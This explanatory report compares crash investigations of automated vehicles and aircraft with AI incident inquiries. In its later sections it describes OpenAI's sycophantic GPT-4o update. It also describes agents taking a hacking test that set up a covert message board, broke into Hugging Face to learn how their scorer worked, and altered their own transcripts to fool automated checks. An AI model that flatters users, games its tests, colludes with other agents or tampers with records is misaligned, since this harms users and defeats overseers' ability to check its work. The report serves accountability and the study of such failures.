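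Several reconstructions tested whether different equipment would have changed the outcome. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, drove a standard Volvo of the same model at a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber simulated the crash with its software of September 2018 and found that the vehicle would have recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Thatcham's result is the better evidence because an outsider obtained it with a real car, whereas Uber was testing its own revised software on a crash whose details it already knew.

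The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet that controlled the driving system, but the tablet's log showed no activity just before the crash. Her phone records showed that she had been streaming a television programme for the whole trip. Investigators estimated from braking tests and sight lines that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

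The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of protection against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage.

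Naming the operator's lapse as the probable cause may seem to let the company off lightly. But the recommendations are what could change later tests, and none of the six concerned her. The NTSB asked Uber to finish setting up a system for managing safety risks. It asked Arizona to require a risk plan from anyone who wanted to test such vehicles, and to have experts review the plan before granting a permit. It asked the association of state vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same. The remaining two went to NHTSA:

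- Require anyone testing a developmental driving system on public roads to submit a *safety self-assessment*, a report on how they manage its risks (H-19-47).
- Evaluate those reports continuously and determine whether they include appropriate safeguards, such as monitoring the operator's attention (H-19-48).

NHTSA already invited such reports, but submission was voluntary and the agency published no evaluation of them. By the time the NTSB issued its own report, 16 companies had submitted one to NHTSA, while 62 held testing permits in California alone.

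### What NHTSA did with the recommendations

| Date | Event | Days since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2018 | Arizona's governor orders the suspension of Uber's tests | 8 |
| 20 December 2018 | Uber resumes road tests under new rules | 277 |
| 19 November 2019 | NTSB adopts its final report | 611 |
| 11 December 2019 | NTSB sends its recommendations to NHTSA | 633 |
| 6 March 2020 | NHTSA declines to require self-assessments | 719 |
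| 3 December 2020 | NHTSA asks for comments on a possible safety framework | 991 |

NHTSA (2020) answered both recommendations in one letter, 86 days after the NTSB sent them. It said it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate the reports for safety, and it considered voluntary disclosure the best and quickest approach for the time being. It promised to reconsider the recommendations when there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to grade its response as acceptable. Koopman records that the NTSB graded the response unacceptable for both recommendations.

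NHTSA had a point about measurement. The NTSB itself cites criticism of a California rule that requires companies to report how often their driving systems disengage. A developer can lower that number by letting the system keep driving in riskier situations, so a more cautious developer looks worse. However, the NTSB has the stronger case on much of what went wrong in Tempe, which a reviewer could have detected without a sophisticated metric. The reviewer could have asked Uber who was checking that its lone operator watched the road, and a company with no good answer should not have been testing there.

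In December 2020, NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), an advance notice that did not propose a rule, sought comments on how the agency might define, assess and manage the safety of automated driving. In its comments, the NTSB (2021) again asked for a requirement that safety-critical information on developmental systems be available and evaluated. In later comments on automated commercial vehicles, the NTSB listed recommendations that still needed action from the transport department and others.

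The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* reports that the agency closed its recommendation to Uber's group on 26 April 2024, by which time another developer had acquired the group. It gives no closing date for the self-assessment requirement, so on that record the federal revision time had already passed six years and was still running.

Uber changed its own rules much sooner. When it resumed testing, it put two people in each vehicle, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed cameras that raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. It stopped discarding an object's earlier positions and removed the one-second hold. It limited its tests to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. These changes applied only to Uber, and they came 334 days before the final report because NTSB investigators had discussed safety problems with the company as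 they found them and Uber had commissioned an outside review.

### Cruise and the crash-reporting order

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was operating during or just before the crash. Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash and ten days to send an update, and since June 2025 they have had five days. NHTSA learns from these reports what went wrong after a crash has happened, whereas the NTSB had wanted it to review safeguards before testing began. NHTSA also relies on companies to give a full account.

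On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her and stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as an impact on the car's side, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met the next day with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the state's permits. The department later said it had seen video only up to the first stop and had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. In January 2024, a law firm hired by Cruise reported that staff had tried to show the whole video, but that connection problems may have kept officials from seeing it all. The firm also found that nobody had told the officials about the dragging. Cruise also left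 the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA under the crash-reporting order.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty on 30 September 2024, almost a year after the crash. In November 2024, Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

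Officials had the legal authority to require crash reports, and the footage existed, but they could not ask about a part of the crash they did not know had happened. The penalties may deter other companies, but they came too late to help the officials who were deciding that October whether Cruise's cars should stay on the road. A requirement to hand over the original sensor data and video after a serious crash would have been a better safeguard than a written summary. In Tempe, the NTSB had such data and could check the company's account against it.

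### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past such buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta from May 2025 and 23 in Austin. Cameras on the buses revealed the Austin incidents, which the crash-reporting order would not have brought to light because none involved a collision.

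NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2025. Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November and filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles in December, but the violations continued. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were on the road, and the company refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*. Waymo said that the update had materially improved its vehicles' performance and that they did better than human drivers around school buses, whereas Koopman roughly estimates that they might be ten times worse.

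The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (Land Line, 2026) summarises the agency's preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January, after the software update. The Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for the bus. It then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "Is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the vehicle drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

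In this incident, the software stopped correctly, but a person then gave it the wrong answer. A test of the software alone would have missed this failure, just as a test of Uber's software would have missed the operator watching television. An evaluation of such a system has to include the people it relies on, working at their normal pace and seeing only what they would see on the job.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the software update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

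The comparison does not prove that the update failed. The period after the update may have been longer, with more vehicles on the road and more people watching for violations. To tell whether the update worked, NHTSA would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after it, but the public filing does not give even the total number of incidents. Still, 354 days passed between the update and the formal inquiry into whether it had worked.

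By March the NTSB had published its preliminary findings and was still investigating. CBS News reported that the investigation was expected to take 12 to 14 months, which would put the final report between January and March 2027, while Koopman allows up to 24 months. Any recommendations on how to test the vehicles around school buses would normally come with that report. Koopman has already suggested a federal standard, which NHTSA could adopt, with a road test for high-risk situations such as school buses, red lights and railway crossings. He accepts that passing would not prove a vehicle safe, but the test would keep clearly incapable ones off the road.

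### From finding to rule in aviation

Rule-making can be slow for established technology too. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, killing all 67 people aboard both aircraft. The NTSB (2026) completed its investigation in about a year, making 74 findings and 50 recommendations and publishing more than 19,000 pages of evidence.

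Much of the argument since then has been about an aircraft locator system called ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and the FAA has required it in most controlled American airspace since 2020. ADS-B In shows pilots the positions that other aircraft broadcast. The NTSB has recommended it since 2008, but the FAA does not require it. When NTSB investigators simulated the collision with an ADS-B In system on the jet, the crew received warnings 59 and 35 seconds before impact.

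The FAA still did not make ADS-B In compulsory, so supporters turned to Congress. The Senate and the House passed competing bills. In February 2026 the NTSB told lawmakers that it could not support one of them, the ALERT Act, partly because it would not have required ADS-B In on all aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out. *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate after deadly American Airlines-Black Hawk crash* (Funk, 2026) reports that negotiators announced an agreement on civilian aircraft on 17 November 2026, 657 days after the collision. They had not settled the rules for military aircraft, and Congress had not passed the bill. Ted Cruz, one of the senators who announced the agreement, thought Congress could pass it by the end of the year.

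Even a respected investigator with compulsory powers and a simulation of the accident can therefore wait 18 years for a rule. Cost and military secrecy complicate this case, and a new equipment mandate is much harder to adopt than a new test question. But more evidence would probably not have shortened the wait much, because the NTSB had made the recommendation 17 years before the crash.

### Faster instruments

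Transport safety bodies can act before an investigation ends. The NTSB normally publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days, which gives facts but no probable cause. Other operators can use those facts to look for the same hazard without waiting for the analysis.

The NTSB can also issue an *urgent recommendation* when a danger needs immediate action. It issued one on 11 March 2025, 41 days after the Washington collision, asking the FAA to close part of a helicopter route near the airport while planes were using certain runways. The transport secretary acted immediately, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Of the 131 new recommendations that the NTSB issued that year, 14 were urgent. Urgent recommendations are still only advice, and this one succeeded because an official with the power to close the route agreed.

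An *emergency airworthiness directive* is an order that the FAA can send to aircraft operators without first asking for public comment, and it takes effect when they receive it. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The next day the FAA used one of these directives to ground about 171 aircraft of that type until operators had inspected them. The NTSB completed its investigation in June 2025 and determined that four bolts had been missing since Boeing delivered the plane. The FAA could act before the cause was known because it needed to know only which part had failed.

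State permits can serve a similar purpose on the road. Arizona's governor halted Uber's tests eight days after a crash, and California suspended Cruise 22 days after another. The Associated Press reported in a headline on 17 November 2026 that California had banned Waymo from state freeways as an "imminent hazard". Such orders prevent further harm during an investigation, but they do not set what a vehicle must do to pass its next test.

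### How far the analogy with AI goes

Investigations of automated vehicle crashes and AI incidents are most alike in who holds the evidence. After the Tempe crash, as after an AI agent's escape from a test, the most important records were in the developer's own format, and investigators needed its engineers to help read them. The party system secures that help while leaving the conclusions to the investigators. Bills to create an NTSB for AI would have to provide for this arrangement as well as subpoena power. The systems involved in the Tempe crash and the Hugging Face attack were also both being tested when they caused harm.

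Automated vehicles and language models leave different kinds of evidence. Investigators could trace the Tempe failure because Uber's software recorded separate steps, each with a readable output, such as an object, a classification or a predicted path. They could see that the software had no provision for people crossing between junctions. A language model has no comparable list of rules to check, and its chain of thought can leave out what caused its actions. This difference may shrink as cars adopt end-to-end systems, in which a single trained network turns sensor data into driving. Koopman notes that he would expect trouble from such a system in unusual situations with their own rules, such as a stopped school bus.

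AI incidents are also harder to detect than fatal crashes. A fatal crash happens in one place, and police reached the scene in Tempe within six minutes. An AI agent can break into a computer on another continent without its developer noticing for months. The Waymo case falls in between, since nobody was hurt and the count of incidents depended on which school buses had cameras. An investigation board that waited for someone to report a disaster would miss many of the AI incidents it most needed to study.

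Publishing a full transcript of an AI agent's successful attack could also help someone repeat it, whereas a description of Uber's one-second braking hold doesn't help anyone cause harm. An AI investigator would therefore have to redact more than the NTSB does.

Remedies can spread faster in AI than in aviation, at least for models that run on the developer's servers. The developer can change every copy at once, while airlines had to inspect their grounded planes one by one. Developers cannot do this with open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. The United States also has no AI regulator with the FAA's power to ground a product, so an urgent finding about a model would go to the company that made it.

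AI investigators would also have much less time. Anthropic averages 38 days between major releases, so it would have released about 16 models in the 611 days that the Tempe investigation took. The urgent recommendation after the Washington collision took 41 days, about the gap between two releases. To affect the next model's tests, an AI investigator would have to issue most findings as urgent recommendations, before establishing the full cause, and correct them later if they proved wrong.

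## OpenAI's own review of the flattering GPT-4o update, 2025

A company that investigates its own model can work much faster than the NTSB. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI published a detailed account of a failure eight days after it began. An update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had made it *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when this could hurt them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT celebrated hunger after a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for encouragement.

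OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term user feedback. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin", but compared OpenAI's longer one of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), to a good postmortem of a service outage.

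### How training produced the flattery

OpenAI first trains a ChatGPT model to imitate good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score each answer the model writes. The signals include accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

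A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan and the combined reward is (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × user ratings, where *w* is the weight on the ratings.

| Reply | Main signal | User ratings | Combined, *w* = 0.3 | Combined, *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Flattering | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

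Training rewards the flattering reply once *w* exceeds about 0.44, even if neither signal is faulty. Near that point, a small change in the weights reverses which reply training rewards.

The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI had tested the changes individually, and each had looked beneficial, but it now thinks they may have made the model sycophantic when combined. It called this an early assessment and reported no ablations, so the role of the thumbs-up signal is plausible but unmeasured.

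### Why the release tests passed

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test conversations, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an *A/B test*, which gives a new model to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the update seemed to like it. But the A/B test had the same weakness as the new reward signal. Both used users' approval as a sign of quality, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on the test.

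In its safety tests, OpenAI mostly looked for harm that a malicious user might cause. It also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged it, and staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o.

Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it later released Mythos 5.

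### The new release rules

OpenAI promised several changes to its release process, but gave starting dates for few of them.

| Change | Announced | First sign of it in a later release |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | 2 May 2025 | Scores for GPT-5, 7 August 2025 |
| Let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even when the numbers look good | 2 May 2025 | No pass mark or starting date announced |
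| Give more weight to expert testers' impressions | 2 May 2025 | No measure announced |
| Let volunteers try some models early | 2 May 2025 | No starting date announced |
| Add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to the standard safety tests | 27 October 2025 | Results for GPT-5.1, 12 November 2025 |

The revision time for the sycophancy test depends on what counts as a requirement. On 2 May, 8 days after the rollout began, OpenAI committed to blocking releases over bad behaviour. It first published scores 105 days after the rollout began, in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's safety tests and their results. If passing the test was a condition of releasing GPT-5, the revision time was somewhere between 8 and 105 days. The published scores don't prove that it was, because OpenAI might have released the model with worse ones. By May 2025, OpenAI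 had issued five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, about one every ten weeks. At that rate, it could have released another update under the old tests within the 105 days.

GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on fixed conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The comparison was with the GPT-4o then in use, not the version OpenAI withdrew in April.

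OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the immediate improvement but argues that this may eventually teach models to flatter people without their noticing. The objection is serious if the training score and the test score are based on the same signs of sycophancy, because a model could then learn to pass the test by avoiding only those signs. OpenAI did not explain how much the two scores differ.

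OpenAI did not regularly publish the sycophancy score. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) does not include one, and neither do the safety tests in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI may still run the test privately, but outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether a later model became more sycophantic.

### Mental health and the courts

In its May account, OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was that people were increasingly using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It was already researching emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made this research part of its release tests.

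On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They had found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and quoted them in their complaint to argue that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility, and other families also sued.

Such cases give the public evidence that OpenAI's review of the April update did not. A family with access to a user's account can read the whole conversation without the developer's permission. A court can order the company to hand over internal records that may show what staff knew and tested. But the plaintiffs choose which messages to quote. OpenAI objected that the excerpts in the Raine complaint lacked context, and it gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not judge the dispute from the full record.

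The Raines also cited the GPT-5 system card as evidence that OpenAI's earlier testing was inadequate. In the card, OpenAI disclosed that its newer tests used conversations with many turns, unlike its older standard set. Such disclosures help other developers improve their tests, but they also give plaintiffs evidence, as written findings about data breaches do.

The dates do not support attributing the new mental-health tests simply to the April update or to the lawsuit. Raine died before the April update, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. OpenAI was already consulting clinicians about how to test for emotional dependency and mental distress when it released GPT-5, 19 days before his parents sued. The lawsuit therefore did not start this work, though it may have sped it up.

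The October tests also did not introduce checks for the kind of harm alleged in the Raine case, because OpenAI already tested for suicide and self-harm. The more relevant gap was in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, published after GPT-5's release, listed safeguards in long conversations among the things the company needed to strengthen. Its *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* also announced a product change, under which ChatGPT would pass conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model.

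### The mental-health tests

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced two additional safety tests 186 days after the April rollout began. One test checks for replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. The other covers users who show signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania.

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At the 500 million weekly users it had reported in April, that would be about 350,000 people. Such signs appeared in about 0.01% of messages, so testers would need a random sample of roughly 30,000 messages for a 95% chance of including at least one. A small A/B test is therefore a poor way to find failures of this kind, and OpenAI built sets of difficult conversations instead. It scored the model's answers automatically and asked clinicians to rate answers.

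| Area | Acceptable answers, August GPT-5 | Acceptable answers, October GPT-5 | Reduction in undesired answers since GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |

The automated scores improved far more than the clinicians' ratings. The two comparisons start from different models, so they are not directly comparable, but the automated gains deserve less trust for two reasons. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly, which favours any new model with different weaknesses. OpenAI also used the same written guides to teach the model and to track its performance. The clinicians' ratings are imperfect too, since the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77%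 of the time.

These tests stayed in use. GPT-5.1 was the first new model to go through them before release, and its Instant version scored slightly worse than the October model on both. OpenAI released it anyway and promised further work. The release was defensible because the regressions were small and the model still beat the August version. But it shows that a promise to block releases means little to outsiders who do not know the pass mark.

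By May 2026, OpenAI had replaced fixed test conversations with simulated users who respond to what the model writes, and it graded every reply instead of only the last. These tests are better suited to failures that build up over a long exchange. GPT-5.5 Instant did somewhat worse on emotional reliance, though OpenAI found the difference was not statistically significant. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi saw no improvement in the related GPT-5.5 model's mental-health results.

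OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* added dedicated tests for users under 18. In September, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI reviewed the April update quickly because its staff knew which rewards they had changed, could run both versions of the model, and could ask the testers what had bothered them. An outside investigator might have spent weeks negotiating for that access. The review was also candid about a decision that embarrassed the company. An outsider who saw only the test scores might never have learned that some testers had doubts.

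But nobody outside OpenAI verified the explanation. The company did not publish the weights of its reward signals, the scores that had looked good, or the number of testers who had objected. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a review from July 2025, compared the April update with OpenAI's public safety commitments. That comparison can show whether the company met its commitments, but not whether it found the right cause. OpenAI also disclosed little about the contents of its later tests beyond the names of broad categories, which Willison complained about that November.

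There is also little outside evidence on whether the flattery decreased. The reductions of 69% and 75% are OpenAI's own measurements. In a double-blind study, Surge AI, a company that supplies human evaluations of models, had 490 paid evaluators compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 850 conversations, but it was studying why some users preferred GPT-4o, not whether GPT-5 flatters people less. For a stronger check, outside researchers would need access to the withdrawn April model, its replacement and GPT-5, and would write test conversations that OpenAI had not used in training.

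Other developers could learn from OpenAI's account, since any company that rewards a model for users' approval risks the same failure. But none of them had to add a sycophancy test because of it.

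## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, 2026

OpenAI reviewed the flattering GPT-4o update on its own, but after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it let three outside researchers read the agents' transcripts and publish their findings. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is the main source on the agents' behaviour, and they are unusually frank in it about what they could not examine.

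### The attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, the agent is given a software flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden string called a *flag*. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Many tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, and agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but on the evening of 8 July one of them began leaving messages for the others in a software store they all shared. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board.

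The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. As far as the investigators could tell, submitting it would have been enough to pass. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any flag they had got by cheating. OpenAI had not implemented such a check, but hundreds of agents spent days working on ways to fool it.

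The agents attacked Hugging Face because they expected test records stored there to show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, it found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and that afternoon another agent began running its own code there. About 1,200 agents used the message board during the period, and about 700 of them joined the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time, and the investigators never learned why.

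| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Agents begin extracting files from Hugging Face | 0 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an autonomous AI agent | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 29 July | OpenAI and the investigators agree terms, and work begins | 18 |
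| 26 August | The investigators and OpenAI publish separate reports | 46 |

The date of attribution comes from OpenAI's August technical report. The public knew little for several weeks before that. According to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), neither company had given the exact date of the attack by 24 July. OpenAI had promised a review with outside advisers and a technical report, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating.

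The attack began on 11 July, but the behaviour behind it started earlier. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the shared software store, where they were already leaving one another messages. On 4 July, they used the store so heavily that it failed, and OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July and restarted the experiments on 7 July. It later said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Counting from 26 June instead of 11 July would add 15 days to every figure in the table.

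According to OpenAI, the switch to a fresh store also erased every message on the earlier board, so the investigators had only one transcript from before 6 July to show how the agents had communicated. OpenAI presumably thought it was repairing a security fault and had no reason to expect an inquiry. The loss is a good reason to copy an affected system before repairing it, even when the damage looks minor.

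### The questions and the dates

The investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI the day after METR published its framework for such inquiries. The agreement set seven questions, six of which had close counterparts in the framework. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was about the test.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which models took part? | An unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, for about 5%. OpenAI had switched off Sol's usual filters against hacking for the test. |
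| What instructions did the agents have? | They had ordinary ExploitGym tasks, which told them to use only the named flaw. On the board, they also received requests from other agents. |
| What did they do, and in what order? | They set up the board on 8 July, attacked on 11 July, and mostly stopped on 12 and 13 July. |
| How did they reason? | Their chains of thought often acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds. The usual reasons for joining were to learn about the scorer and to help other agents. |
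| Did they conceal their actions? | They often tried to get around automated checks and rarely reasoned about deceiving people. |
| Did they collaborate? | They did so extensively, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. |
| Did the test contribute? | It did, because impossible tasks led agents to search widely for ways to cheat. |

The answers on collaboration and reasoning changed the public account of the attack most. The Decoder reported in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. The investigators found that the agents mostly had the solutions already and wanted information about the scorer. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage to swap it out. Revising the test to hide the solutions better would address theft, but these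 agents would still have had a reason to attack.

The agents also assigned each other work instead of just copying from a shared notice. One agent handed its work to another that had the same task and a larger budget, and the second agent then sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this second agent. To help the others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

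Few agents held back. One refused to approve an email to the owner of a stolen account, saying it would be social engineering, and the agent that had asked for approval dropped the plan. But the agent that refused had itself found the credentials and the way into the server. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

The agreement excluded three subjects that METR's framework covers: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI's changes to its tests are therefore based on its own account of what needed fixing.

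The investigators recorded at least one promising lead that they could not follow up because it fell outside these limits. An OpenAI researcher told them that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some settings. This training might explain why the agents treated messages from strangers as instructions. If it does, better isolation would not remove the tendency.

OpenAI also set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. By its account, a model first gained administrator access to the store on the start date, a claim the investigators were not allowed to verify. The period ends with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face, which makes sense for an inquiry into that attack but leaves out the following days, when the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a republished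 New York Times story, reports that Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, considers this later episode probably more important for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI has fixed it. His criticism of the inquiry's terms carries some weight because his own chief scientist helped conduct it.

### Six days on the premises

The investigators could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. OpenAI's staff collected the data they asked for, so the investigators never searched the company's systems themselves. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI did not pay the investigators, in line with METR's policy, but it gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth about $400,000 at normal prices.

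The investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers had no access either. This was a reasonable precaution after the model had hacked another company, but it ruled out reruns that could test the report's explanations. For example, the investigators infer from the agents' reasoning text that a mistaken belief about the scorer led to the attack. An experimenter could give fresh copies of the model the same tasks, truthfully tell half the copies that no one will check how they got the flag, and compare how many in each group start looking for ways to tamper with the scorer. Without that comparison, the explanation remains untested, though it is plausible and well documented.

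OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days. It invited the investigators back twice, and each visit changed what they could conclude.

| Visit | Evidence | State of the findings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 200 more; the full copy of the message board arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so transcripts, with more time to study them | A clearer picture of the agents' reasoning, but transcripts for only about 30% of the relevant activity |
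| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in all | A little over 90% of activity on the board, a chronology of the large joint projects, and the discovery that agents had altered records |

The first set was incomplete because OpenAI had assembled it by searching for signs of particular steps in the break-in, so it over-represented agents that had taken those steps. It could easily have misled investigators who had nothing else, because they would have seen plenty of hacking and much less of the organisation behind it.

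The investigators used the message board to estimate how much was missing from their set of transcripts, since the transcript of any agent that posted a message should contain the action that posted it. They drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack, but they could trace only 3 of those 15 to an agent in their set. With such a small sample, the true traceable share could be between about 7% and 45%. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated the share at roughly 30% after allowing for missed matches.

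The company then collected a larger set using a much simpler rule, taking every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's location. This time, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that wrote them and found a likely author for 6 more. The agents in this set had therefore produced nearly all the traffic, although gaps in individual transcripts left part of it undocumented. Because the sample was only 100 messages, the share of all messages that could be traced exactly might be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

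On 3 August, the investigators proposed collecting broader data but offered to continue without it if they could describe what was missing. OpenAI chose to continue without it, which was quicker. After the investigators warned in a second draft that the report might have missed important events, OpenAI confirmed the gap with its own larger sample and gathered more transcripts. It deserves some credit for this, since the investigators had no power to demand it. The prospect of a published report with an embarrassing limitation seems to have persuaded the company.

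The larger set also came very late. Cotra told The Indian Express that her team learned how the agents had organised themselves only on its last day in the building. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the investigators' report would have omitted the joint projects and the altered transcripts, and might have had no reliable estimate of how much it left out.

### Transcripts that the agents had altered

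Some of the agents under investigation had tampered with their own transcripts. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%, differed from what the agent had done at one or more points.

All the alterations the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents' chains of thought also indicated that they aimed to fool the automated scorer, not a human reader. At least a fifth of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering, and an earlier count with looser criteria put the share at about half. The agents did not appear to alter their reasoning text, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too.

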